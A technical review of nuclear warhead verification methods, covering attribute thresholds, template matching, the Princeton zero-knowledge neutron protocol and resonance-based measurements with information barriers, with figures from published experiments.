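A more precise measurement reduces both error rates. If the typical measurement error fell to 50 grams, each rate would be about 2 percent at the 2,000-gram threshold. But halving a random counting error takes four times as long, and reducing it from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about a hundred times as long. Johnson describes the counting time needed for an isotopic ratio accurate to 1 percent as prohibitive. Göttsche and Kirchner argue that methods less sensitive to shielding and shape would also let the parties set thresholds closer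 to the real values.

Random error gives the host some protection because the inspector can't be sure what a single light means. An inspector who thought the two items in this example equally likely would gain one bit of information from an error-free test with a 2,000-gram threshold, but only about 0.37 bits if the test had a 100-gram error.

Repeating the test removes this protection. The 2,100-gram item passes 84 percent of the time. An inspector who sees 84 green lights in 100 independent measurements, and knows the size of the random error, can infer that the item is about one typical error above the threshold. The inspector can then estimate the secret mass at 2,100 grams, give or take about 15. Macdonald and Kemp also find that the inspector keeps learning with each repetition, although normally less each time.

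A host with items near the threshold would therefore want to limit repeats, but it would also want another try after a false rejection. If all of a host's items are far above the threshold, every light will almost certainly be green and repeats will reveal little, which gives hosts another reason to prefer low thresholds.

### Several coarse tests together

Adding other tests can make up for a low mass threshold. Yan and Glaser describe the ideal as a set of attributes that only a warhead or component can meet all at once. If one in ten false items passes each of three tests, and the results are independent, one in a thousand passes all three.

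The condition about unrelated tests matters. A lump of metal from a melted-down pit is both old and has the right isotopic ratio because its plutonium came from a weapon. Someone who has already tested the ratio learns little from testing the age. A second test excludes much more if it looks for something that objects passing the first usually lack.

An American and Russian prototype shows how this might work for a complete warhead. *Multi-aspect System for Measurement of Attributes of Fissile Materials and Explosives* (Kostenko, Rubanenko and colleagues, 2007) describes a system with eight yes-or-no tests. Three are for plutonium, three for enriched uranium, and two for the presence and mass of high explosive. A can of plutonium from storage could pass all three plutonium tests, but it would normally contain no explosive.

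The added tests were harder to carry out. The system recognised plutonium and its isotopic quality quite easily. It took about two hours to detect a little more than 1 kilogram of simulated explosive, and the masses of uranium and explosive were the hardest attributes to measure. To measure uranium mass, the team first had to calibrate the system with mock-ups of similar composition that had ordinary uranium parts in place of enriched ones. A suitable mock-up of a real warhead could reveal its design.

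More tests also mean more chances for a genuine item to fail. If it passes each test 98 percent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, it passes three tests 94 percent of the time and eight tests only 85 percent of the time. The parties could prevent this by loosening each threshold, but then each test would exclude less.

Leakage also adds up across tests. Eight separate lights could give the inspector up to eight bits of information on average, compared with one bit from a single light. A host could limit this by having the equipment show a single light that turns green only if the item passes every test. After a red light, the inspector would not know whether the problem was the plutonium or the explosive. This protects the host but makes a false rejection harder for an honest host to explain.

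Even a good combination may not stop a host that builds a fake to pass it. Explosive is cheap compared with plutonium, and a host could pack some beside the can. The extra test catches mislabelled items and carelessly made fakes. It makes deliberate cheating much more expensive only if the fake needs something scarce, or if its parts have to fit together as they do in a real warhead.

### Are the attributes themselves secret?

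Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, raise the more basic objection that a list of attributes may itself be sensitive, because the attributes have to describe real warheads. The list may still be incomplete, and a fake could pass every test on it. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that if the host makes the attributes broad enough to be safe, they no longer catch many kinds of fake.

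Both papers are by MIT researchers who were developing a rival method and so had some reason to stress the weaknesses of attributes. But Luke's account of the AVNG, an attribute system, points to the same difficulty.

The objection is strongest when a test has to identify a particular type of warhead. A mass range narrow enough to exclude most fakes would reveal a fact about the design to everyone who read the agreement. An information barrier hides only the measurements, so it would not protect the range.

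If the inspector only needs to confirm a minimum amount of plutonium, a loose threshold such as 500 grams or 2 kilograms may be enough. For an agreement that has to identify warheads, Vavrek and colleagues prefer templates, which need no agreed list of attributes.

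## Template matching and the Princeton zero-knowledge protocol

A template system compares each item with a reference item, so the parties never have to name a mass or an isotopic ratio. They still have to choose a threshold for how large the difference can be before an item fails, because two measurements of the same object differ slightly, and two warheads built to the same design differ a little more.

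### TRIS and its 16 numbers

The best-known template system is Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It is based on equipment that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in their containers. According to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), TRIS sorts gamma rays into 16 energy ranges, or bins, and uses the 16 totals as the template. A robust, low-resolution detector is enough for this, and it records less detail that someone could steal.

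The 16 totals are nevertheless secret. TRIS stores them under a digital signature that covers the whole set, so an inspector can check that nobody has changed the template but can't see any part of it.

Glaser and his co-authors proposed putting the template on a punched card instead. Their prototype has 12 bins, each 250 keV wide, and stops after exactly 262,144 counts, which takes two or three minutes with plutonium. The host measures a warhead in private and punches the 12 totals into the card as binary numbers. The host also fills 208 of the card's 512 positions with arbitrary digits.

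When the system reads the card, it displays a hash, a string of 512 bits calculated from the pattern of holes. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the card, or make a different card with the same hash. Without the arbitrary digits, an inspector might have been able to hash many plausible templates until one matched. The parties then measure a reference item. If it matches the card, the inspector writes down the hash, and at each later inspection checks that the host's card still produces the same hash.

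The system compares a new item with the card by calculating:

χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (N − T)² ÷ T

N is the measured count in a bin and T is the count on the card. For a genuine item, random fluctuations alone give an average total of about 11. Glaser and colleagues suggest a threshold of 30, which they estimate would reject a genuine item about once in 1,000 measurements. They measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and every result was well below 30.

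This threshold comes from statistics rather than a weapon's design, but it still determines which fakes can pass. Suppose a fake matches the template except in one bin, where it gives 3 percent fewer than the expected 10,000 counts. The shortfall of 300 adds 300² ÷ 10,000 = 9 to the total, bringing its average to about 20, so the fake usually passes. A 6 percent shortfall adds 36, so the fake usually fails.

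A longer measurement would detect smaller differences, but also differences between genuine warheads, whose materials and ages vary. The host might then ask for a threshold of 60. The inspector would learn something from that request about how much the host's warheads vary.

The fixed total also means that the system compares the proportions of the spectrum rather than its strength. A weaker copy with the same proportions would take longer to measure, and Glaser and colleagues suggest that the host could hide the measuring time. But the copy would not match perfectly, because the small thorium source beside the detector, used for calibration, would supply a larger share of the counts for a weaker item.

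#### Masks that uncover part of the card

The host can cover the card with a mask that shows only part of it. One mask in the paper exposes the leading binary digits in eight bins. If those positions have no holes, the inspector knows that four of the bins contain fewer than 8,192 counts each and the other four fewer than 4,096. Another mask exposes the entire bin where the thorium source dominates, so the inspector can check the calibration.

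A mask of the first kind turns a template back into a set of attributes. Its limits are thresholds, and Glaser and colleagues write that they could help confirm bounds on plutonium mass. Like any other threshold, a limit can reveal more than it states. An inspector who assumes that the host has offered the tightest limit it can will infer from "fewer than 8,192" that the count is probably between 4,096 and 8,192.

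The parties can postpone this choice, because a new mask changes neither the card nor its hash. But a punched card protects only the template. The host and the inspector still need to trust the electronics that measure the item and check whether it matches the template. The prototype uses a 1970s processor for this reason, but Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet authenticated an information barrier.

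### Comparing two items without recording either one

In 2014 Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and Robert Goldston of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory published a method designed to work without an information barrier. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* adapts a cryptographic idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

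"A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification" explains the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice has two cups with 30 marbles in each, and wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him the number. She privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets and finds 100 in each. He knew beforehand that an honest Alice would produce 100, so he doesn't learn from the count how many marbles were in the cups.

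If the cups held 30 and 25, Alice would need buckets with 70 and 75. Half the time, Bob would pair each cup with the wrong bucket and find 105 and 95, which would expose the cheating and also reveal that the cups differ by five.

In a warhead inspection, the marbles are neutrons. A generator fires neutrons at the item, and detectors behind it record how many pass through each part. Their counts form an image called a radiograph, which would normally be highly secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, a paper from 2013, describe the procedure for one reference item and one inspected item:

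1. The parties agree on a number, N-max. It is the count that a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and which detector positions to use.
3. The host, who knows the radiograph of a genuine warhead, prepares two detectors for each position. Each already contains N-max minus the count that the warhead should add. This starting count is called the preload.
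4. The inspector chooses which detector in each pair goes behind the reference item and which goes behind the inspected item.
5. The parties expose both items to the same quantity of neutrons and read the detectors. If the items are the same, every detector should show N-max, apart from random fluctuations.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble that stays in place. The host can therefore preload the tubes with bubbles before the inspection, and the warhead measurement can add more, without any electronics that someone could tamper with. The host covers the tubes, for example with black tape, because an inspector who saw the preloads could calculate the radiograph from them.

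An earlier version of the idea had no agreed total. Glaser, Barak and Goldston introduced the idea in a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They proposed that the host start both detectors in a pair at the same secret random number. The detectors would record only three binary digits and roll over like an odometer, so each final reading would look random and only the difference between two readings would carry information. Nobody had built such a detector. Bubble detectors already existed, but using them required agreeing on N-max.

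### Why the preload must be random

Neutron counts fluctuate. If a detector records 1,500 neutrons on average, repeated measurements will follow a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or about 39. The size of the fluctuations therefore depends on the average and could reveal it.

Suppose N-max is 5,000. On average, 1,500 neutrons are recorded behind a thick part of the warhead and 4,200 behind a thin part, so the preloads are 3,500 and 800. Both detectors average 5,000 at the end, but the spread of their totals depends on how the host made the preloads:

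| Position | Preload | Count through the item | Standard deviation with an exact preload | Standard deviation with a Poisson preload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick part | 3,500 | 1,500 | 39 | 71 |
| Thin part | 800 | 4,200 | 65 | 71 |

If the host put exactly 3,500 bubbles in the tube every time, only the 1,500 from the measurement would fluctuate. An inspector who saw 50 repeats could estimate the standard deviation to within about 10 percent, square it, and get a rough value for the secret count. Doing this at every position would produce a blurry radiograph.

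The leak disappears if the preload has Poisson fluctuations too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71, at every detector position. The inspector could have generated such numbers on a computer without visiting the warhead. The host can produce this kind of preload by exposing the tube to neutrons for the right time.

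The protocol meets the condition for a perfect barrier, p(X|Y) = p(X), which a working attribute test can rarely satisfy, but only when the host is honest and its items match. If the host presents a fake, the protocol does not guarantee that the host's secrets are safe.

### What the fluctuations can hide

A standard deviation of 71 is 1.4 percent of 5,000. Any difference much smaller than this is invisible in a single detector.

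*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that 2.54 centimetres of steel removes 44 percent of a beam of neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). A detector behind that much steel would record about 2,800 of 5,000 neutrons. Ignoring scattered neutrons, if a host shaved one millimetre off the steel, the count would rise by only about 65, too little for one detector to show. With 100 detectors behind the thinner steel, the average count would rise by the same 65, but its standard deviation would be only 7, so the change would be obvious.

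The protocol is therefore weakest against small changes in a small area. The 2014 simulations used an object that laboratories use to test imaging equipment, a ball about 19 centimetres across made of rings of tungsten, steel and other materials. Glaser and Goldston's 2015 slides, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe two of the simulated fakes. In one, lead rings replaced the tungsten. In the other, the outer tungsten ring was missing a 543-gram piece, about 7 percent of all the tungsten. The published abstract reports "a high degree of discrimination" in such cases.

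An inspector would care about changes like these, but they are fairly large. Solid tungsten is so dense that 543 grams takes up about 28 cubic centimetres. The simulations do not show that the protocol would detect a few grams missing from a pit, though few hosts would have much reason to cheat by so little.

With 14 MeV neutrons, the method also gives more information about shape and density than about isotopes, so the Princeton group proposed additional measurements at lower energies.

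### What each random choice adds

A host with one fake can prepare one detector array to match the fake and another to match the reference item. If the inspector pairs the arrays and items as the host hopes, both items give N-max; otherwise, both give the wrong counts. Each round therefore has a 50 percent chance of catching the host, provided the difference is large enough to see.

After n rounds with new preloads and new random choices, the chance of catching the host at least once is:

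1 − (1/2)ⁿ

The chance of detecting a fake item is 50 percent after one round, 75 percent after two and about 97 percent after five. Each round that the item passes doubles the odds that it is genuine, so an inspector who started with odds of 4 to 1 would have odds of 128 to 1 after the item passed five rounds.

Testing many items together takes fewer measurements than testing each one over several rounds. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, considers 25 items and one reference item. The host prepares 26 preloaded sets, and the inspector assigns them to the items at random. A host that hides one fake must include one set made for it, and the chance that this set goes to the fake is 1 in 26. The host is therefore caught 96 percent of the time, after 26 measurements.

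The same odds apply if all 25 items are fakes. The host then makes 25 sets for the fakes and one for the reference item, and escapes detection only if the inspector by chance gives that one set to the reference. A mixture is much riskier for the host. With five fakes among ten items, including the reference, the inspector would have to give the five sets made for the fakes to exactly those items, which has a 1 in 252 chance. A cheating host would do best to use either one fake or all fakes, and using all fakes gains it far more for the same risk.

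These figures assume that a mismatched item always fails. Philippe and colleagues allow for imperfect measurements with a second probability, β, the chance that a mismatched item passes anyway. With n items in total, the host's best chance of escaping is:

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

For ten items and a β of 10 percent, this is 19 percent. The inspector can reduce the 1/n term with more items or rounds. β depends on the number of neutrons and the tolerance the parties have agreed to.

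### The experiment at Princeton in 2016

Philippe and colleagues tried the method with 14-MeV neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their reference item was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood that represented a warhead's container. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the item.

The group first took ten radiographs of the reference item and calculated the preloads from them. They then tested a matching pattern and four fakes, measuring each one ten times. Each measurement took about four minutes, with about 120 bubbles per detector, and they added the ten results together for an N-max of 1,191.

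To compare the counts with N-max, they squared the difference at each detector, divided it by the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation), and added up the seven results. This total, T, should be about 7 for a matching item. The last column gives the chance that a matching item would produce a T at least as large as the one observed.

| Inspected pattern | T | Chance for a matching item |
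|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453.4 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave results that looked like random fluctuations around 1,191, as it should have. Three of the fakes were unmistakable.

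Whether the fake aluminium cube passes depends on what share of matching items the parties agree to reject. At 5 percent, the threshold for T is about 14.1 and the cube fails. At 1 percent, the threshold is about 18.5 and it passes. Philippe and colleagues call this a possible detection, depending on the parties' agreement, and suggest stricter criteria or repeated tests. Collecting four times as many bubbles would probably raise T to about 50, and the cube would then fail at either threshold.

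The fluctuations were also larger than they need to be. An ideal measurement would have had a standard deviation of √1,191, or about 35 bubbles, but here it was about 54. Part of the excess came from calibrating the detectors, and the rest from random errors in the ten reference radiographs.

Those errors could leak information. A host that calculates every preload from the same radiographs repeats the same errors each time, so an inspector who averaged results from many genuine items would see them as a fixed pattern. The size of the errors at each position depends on the secret count there. The host can prevent this leak by measuring the reference item for much longer before the inspection.

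The experiment is good evidence that preloading works with real detectors, but it used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every preload was made for the real reference pattern, so the experiment did not include the cheating that the inspector's random choice is meant to catch.

### Criticism from Sandia

Specialists in radiation detectors, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia in September 2014 to examine the protocol. MacArthur joined them from Los Alamos. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) presents their findings.

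The panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice was one of the protocol's most valuable features. Even a host that controls the equipment cannot predict this choice, and the same idea could be useful with other kinds of detectors. The panel was less convinced that the protocol would work as smoothly with warheads as it does in mathematics.

#### Time

Cryptographers can repeat a proof thousands of times on a computer, but the panel expected one warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours. It thought many more than a few tens of measurements per item would be impractical. If each measurement took an hour, seven rounds, each measuring one item and one reference, would take 14 hours and give a 99 percent chance of catching a fake.

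The batch method of Philippe, Barak and Glaser largely answers this objection for a large stock of identical warheads. It helps much less if the host has only two or three of a type.

#### Accidental leaks

An honest host can also reveal secrets by mistake. If the warhead is slightly out of place, its image no longer lines up with the preload, and the edges of its parts appear as lines of high and low counts. If the generator delivers too few neutrons, part of the preload remains visible. If it never switches on, the inspector sees the entire preload and can work out the radiograph. The information revealed by smaller errors could add up over many inspections, even if every item passes.

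The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before the inspector reads them. The inspector could still see whether any count was wrong, but not where. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had made the same suggestion in a note to their 2013 paper.

Mixing makes it harder for the inspector to detect differences confined to a few detectors. Suppose that ten neighbouring detectors in an array of 367, the number in the 2013 simulations, each read two standard deviations too high. On a map, the average of those ten is more than six standard deviations too high, which is easy to notice. After mixing, the inspector can only test the whole collection of counts. A sum of squares like the one in the 2016 experiment would rise by about 40 from its expected value of 367, but it normally varies by about 27, so a genuine item could easily produce the same result.

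Glaser and Goldston proposed another protection, in which someone photographs the detectors after the measurement but doesn't develop the film. The host then examines the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing secret, releases them to the inspector, who compares them with the developed photographs. This lets the host stop an accidental leak, but the inspector would notice if the host altered the counts.

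The panel had already pointed out that a host who sees the results first, and can withhold bad ones, could hide a failed test of a fake. The photographs do not solve this, because the inspector never sees them if the host refuses to release the detectors. An agreement could count every refusal as a failure, or allow only a few, but either rule would penalise some honest mistakes.

#### Proving that a fake would fail

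An inspector who has only seen items pass may doubt that the equipment can reject anything. The panel wrote that any verification system would have to demonstrate a rejection. In this protocol, however, a rejection reveals part of the preload, and therefore part of the warhead's design.

The parties could demonstrate rejections on unclassified objects, as Philippe and colleagues did a year later with metal cubes. The inspector can also take away some of the used detectors, reset them by applying pressure and expose them again to check that they work. An inspector has no check this good for an information barrier's processor after it has handled secret data. But neither the demonstration on unclassified objects nor the detector check demonstrates a rejection with the real warhead's preload in place.

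Marleau later worked on a different zero-knowledge system at Sandia. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, describe an imager that uses the neutrons that items emit by themselves, so it needs no neutron generator. They demonstrated a correct match, a correct rejection, and procedures for authenticating the equipment. The system protects information about an item's geometry. It also checks neutron counts against a minimum and a maximum, which is a kind of threshold.

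### Choosing the count and the tolerance

For the radiograph, N-max is an unusually safe number to agree on because it describes the beam and the detectors with no warhead present, so it cannot reveal anything about the warhead. The 500-gram and 2-kilogram thresholds, by contrast, described the container's contents.

The parties cannot always choose N-max this way. The low-energy measurements use neutrons of about 300 keV, but the detectors respond only to neutrons above 500 keV, so they record almost nothing from the beam and count neutrons from fission inside the item. With no item present, the count would be close to zero. The parties have to choose an N-max above the warhead's real count, so the inspector learns from the agreed number that the real count is lower.

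A host might want to set N-max well above the count its item produces. In Glaser and Goldston's simulation, a plutonium ball produced about 1,540 bubbles per detector, and they set N-max at 10,000, roughly six and a half times higher. This reveals very little about the ball, but the total then has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 39 for the 1,540 bubbles alone. An inspector would need about six and a half times as many measurements to detect the same difference as without a preload. As with the mass thresholds, a looser limit protects the host but makes the test less sensitive, although here the inspector can recover the lost sensitivity by measuring for longer.

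The parties also have to agree on a tolerance, which Glaser and colleagues expected to allow for measurement errors and manufacturing differences. In their 2013 simulation, they set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail and need another test. With N-max at 1,000 and 60 to 65 detectors, a simple sum-of-squares test missed the replacement of tungsten with lead less than 1 percent of the time. Other standard tests needed up to 150 detectors. These numbers apply only to that fake, and detecting one closer to the real item would take more detectors.

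The same group's 2012 paper criticised attributes because, once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A tolerance has the same weakness, because a host that knows the neutron energies and the test can calculate which changes are small enough to pass. But while a fake needs 500 grams of plutonium to pass a 500-gram mass test, to pass the Princeton test reliably it must absorb and emit neutrons almost exactly as the reference item does, from every direction the inspector might choose. A fake that good would save the host little plutonium and would be hard to build.

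### Proving that the reference item is a warhead

The protocol shows only that items match one another. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the items a host declares could match because every container is empty. The protocol therefore doesn't solve the initialisation problem that the British and Norwegian partners had described.

TRIS and the punched card also need a trusted reference item, but only once, when the parties validate the template. The Princeton protocol as published in 2014 needs it at every inspection, because the inspector must be able to assign a preload to it. So someone has to guard the reference item between visits, perhaps for years, and the inspector must be confident that nobody has swapped it.

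The usual proposal is to take a warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks. A host would be reluctant to put fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence, but it might put them on a few if it knew inspectors were coming. A Princeton article describes a stronger version, in which the inspector picks several deployed missiles and the parties compare their warheads with all the others. If all the items match and at least one of the deployed warheads is real, they are all real.

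The panel suggested research on the same idea, and the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose half of a host's missiles carry identical fakes and the inspector picks five at random. The host succeeds only if all five are fakes, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Otherwise the selection includes a real warhead that will not match the fakes. To have an even chance, the host would need fakes on about 87 percent of its missiles, which would mean giving up most of its deployed force.

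This works only for warhead types deployed on missiles. If a type exists only in storage, inspectors can't use its deployment on a missile as evidence that a warhead is genuine.

#### A return to attributes

For such a type, the parties could test the reference item for attributes. A simple check for plutonium would rule out the empty containers, and a mass threshold would rule out some other fakes. The mask on the punched card could provide a similar check. Critics who consider attributes too sensitive would also object to this, but the host would have to reveal the answers for only one item of each type, and matching would extend those answers to the other items.

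The thresholds would still be as weak as before. Matching extends the judgement about the reference item to every item that matches it, even if that judgement is wrong. If a host cast seven small cylinders to pass the 500-gram test, it could offer one as the reference item, and the other six would match it.

#### Would cryptographic records help?

The 2025 proposal by Perry and Zhukov uses records rather than measurements. The host keeps a "Warhead Passport" for every warhead. Each entry gives the date, location, status, operation carried out, staff responsible, and identifiers for some components, along with a hash of the previous entry.

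For each new entry, the host sends the other country only a cryptographic commitment, which hides the entry but prevents the host from changing it. A zero-knowledge proof accompanies each commitment and shows that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted time. The other country can later ask the host to reveal particular fields.

A warhead's passport could make it more believable as a reference item. Suppose an inspector picks a warhead from a missile in 2030 and the host presents it again in 2033. The host could open the locations and links in the passport to show everywhere the warhead had been, without gaps. The host would have committed to the earlier entries before it knew which missile the inspector would choose, so it could not invent a history afterwards.

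But the proof is about the host's database. Perry and Zhukov assume that the database is accurate because a false one would be expensive to maintain, would risk losing track of real weapons, and might not match foreign satellite observations. Those reasons justify some confidence, but the system does not measure any warhead, and the inspector would still need seals or a tag to tie a passport to the object in a particular container. Every later entry about where an object went could be true even if the object was already a fake when the host made the first entry.

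## Resonance measurements that compare isotopes as well as shape

A comparison that uses only fast neutrons, like the Princeton experiment, can miss a fake with the right shape and density but the wrong isotopes, because fast neutrons interact with nearly all heavy nuclei in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian point out that a host could therefore keep its weapons-grade pit and present a copy made of reactor-grade plutonium or even depleted uranium, a cheap by-product of enrichment.

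Researchers at MIT used resonances, the energies at which an isotope absorbs gamma rays or neutrons far more readily than at neighbouring energies. Each isotope has its own set, so a resonance measurement can reveal that one isotope has been swapped for another. The inspector can also learn from it which isotopes the item contains and how much of each, so the researchers needed a way to hide that information.

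### Gamma rays and a secret foil

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a gamma ray at a resonance and then emits a new one. Vavrek and colleagues tested a method with three steps:

1. A beam of gamma rays with a wide range of energies passes through the item. Each isotope removes some of the rays at its own resonances.
2. The remaining rays hit a foil that contains the same isotopes. The more of an isotope there is in the item, the less the foil fluoresces at that isotope's resonances.
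3. Germanium detectors record the gamma rays from the foil. Lead shields stop them from detecting rays that come straight from the item.

The inspector sees the spectrum but does not know how thick the foil is. A weak peak could mean that the item contains a lot of the isotope or that the foil contains little. If the foil stays the same, the inspector can still compare the item with a reference item.

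For the experiment, the group used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic as the genuine item. In the fakes, lead of almost the same mass per unit area replaced all or half of the uranium. Each object took about an hour. The group measured the differences from the genuine item in standard deviations:

| Object | Difference in the uranium signal |
|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
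| All lead, two measurements | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| All lead, double thickness | 10.7 |
| Half lead, double thickness | 4.6 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the genuine item passed and every fake failed. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5 for parties more concerned about false rejection, but the half-lead fake would then have passed.

Real warheads are thicker, and the useful resonances of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those in the test. The group estimated that a dedicated facility, with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors, would need 15 to 20 minutes per orientation for one uranium design. The hardest plutonium design would take about five hours.

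The foil alone may not keep the item's thickness secret, because an isotope has several resonances and each peak gives the inspector another equation relating the item's thickness to the foil's. With enough peaks, the inspector might be able to solve for both. The host can prevent this by placing plates of warhead material, also of secret thickness, in the beam with the item. The inspector can then work out only the combined amount of material in the item and plates, which is an upper limit for the item. The experiment did not include these plates. The smooth background under the peaks might also carry information, so the group proposed electronics that would keep only one peak per isotope.

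### Slow neutrons and a mask

Neutron resonance transmission uses neutrons with energies of a few electronvolts, about a million times lower than in the Princeton experiment. A pulsed source releases the neutrons in a short burst, and a detector behind the item records when each one arrives. The arrival time gives the energy:

E = ½ × m × (d ÷ t)²

Here m is the neutron's mass, d is the distance it travels, and t is the time it takes. The counts form a spectrum with dips where isotopes in the item have absorbed neutrons.

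An unprotected spectrum reveals a lot about a material's isotopes. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, measured uranium and reactor-grade plutonium with a portable system two metres long. From measurements of up to two hours, they estimated the uranium's enrichment to within 5 percent of the known value and the plutonium's isotopic composition to within 6 percent.

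In 2018 Hecla and Danagoulian proposed hiding the shape of a pit with a mask that is thick where the pit is thin:

mask thickness = total thickness − thickness of the pit along the same line

The example is based on published estimates of a Soviet warhead, with a hollow pit of inner radius 6.27 centimetres and outer radius 6.7 centimetres. The pit and mask together give a total thickness of 5 centimetres along each neutron's path. A neutron passing through the centre crosses 0.86 centimetres of pit and 4.14 of mask, while one grazing the inner surface crosses 4.72 centimetres of pit and 0.28 of mask. The inspector therefore sees the same image that a flat plate would produce.

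The host hides the isotopes by adding a plate of secret composition. In one simulation with a 2-centimetre plate, pits containing from 70 to 93 percent plutonium-239 could produce the same spectrum. In another, 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect a reactor-grade fake at five standard deviations. Both simulations assumed an ideal detector. A real plate, like the Princeton preloads, would have to line up closely with the pit.

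Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used a simpler arrangement that produces no image. A single detector counts all the neutrons that pass through both the item and a flat filter of secret composition. They tested it at an accelerator, used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, and measured each object for about five minutes.

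The reference was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten. The test rejected cylinders with more tungsten and less molybdenum. It accepted a square block with the same layers when the block faced the beam, but rejected it when it was rotated by 45 or 90 degrees. Genuine copies passed at all three angles.

In this method the inspector sees the whole spectrum, but it is the combined spectrum of the item and the filter. Engel and Danagoulian calculated that an inspector measuring a 3.4-kilogram pit behind 6 centimetres of plutonium filter could infer only that the pit's mass was between zero and 45 kilograms, which is too wide a range to be useful. But a solid ball of 3.4 kilograms would be thicker than the pit and filter combined, so the inspector might realise that the pit was hollow. A 6.8-centimetre filter would prevent this.

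The inspector could also learn the shape by comparing results from the same filter at several angles, so the host needs a new filter for each angle. A dip could also reveal a material that the inspector did not know was there. To prevent this, the host could put samples of every element with resonances in the measured range into the filter, or the parties could block all neutrons outside an agreed range of energies. Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge.

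### A barrier made of about 500 parts

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, keep the secret filter but discard most of the spectrum before anything can record it. Their circuit has about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, and no software. It works in five steps:

1. Each time the neutron generator fires, the circuit empties a capacitor. A constant current then recharges it, so its voltage shows how much time has passed.
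2. Two comparators check this voltage against preset levels, one for the start of an agreed time window and one for the end.
3. Outside the window, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground. Inside it, the signal goes through.
4. The next stage keeps only pulses of the size that neutrons produce, which excludes most gamma rays.
5. A counter adds up the pulses and displays the total in binary on a row of lights.

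Because arrival time depends on energy, each time window admits neutrons in one range of energies. The operators set the window with an oscilloscope before the inspection and then disconnect the oscilloscope. The inspector gets a count instead of a yes or no answer, so the barrier restricts the information and the filter hides what the inspector could otherwise infer about the item from the count.

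Only 15 of the parts handle signals from outside the window. Inspectors can X-ray or dismantle every part, whereas a modern chip has millions of transistors too small for X-rays to show. The circuit should therefore be much easier to authenticate than a chip, but Kowitt and colleagues have not written a procedure for authenticating it. Someone could still tamper with a part before delivery. The detector, cables and neutron generator also need checking, and the detector's signal contains the full spectrum until it reaches the circuit.

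For the equipment as a whole, they repeat Engel and Danagoulian's suggestion that the inspector supply n copies and the host take apart all but two. If the inspector has tampered with two copies, the chance that the host leaves exactly those two intact is 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies.

### Highly enriched and depleted uranium

The group tested the circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They used a 0.7-millimetre foil of 91.7 percent uranium-235 as the genuine item, a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium as the fake, and strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 percent as the secret filter.

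The first window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds and covered a uranium-235 resonance at 8.8 electronvolts. The second ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. It was meant to catch a host who replaced the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons at all energies. The ratio of the first window's count rate to the second's falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises.

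| Date | Item | Total counting time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | enriched | 26 minutes | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| 2 September | enriched | 42 minutes | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| 3 September | enriched | 71 minutes | 0.388 ± 0.014 |
| 3 September | depleted | 49 minutes | 0.453 ± 0.019 |
| 3 September | enriched | 78 minutes | 0.390 ± 0.013 |
| 4 September | enriched | 118 minutes | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
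| 4 September | depleted | 74 minutes | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

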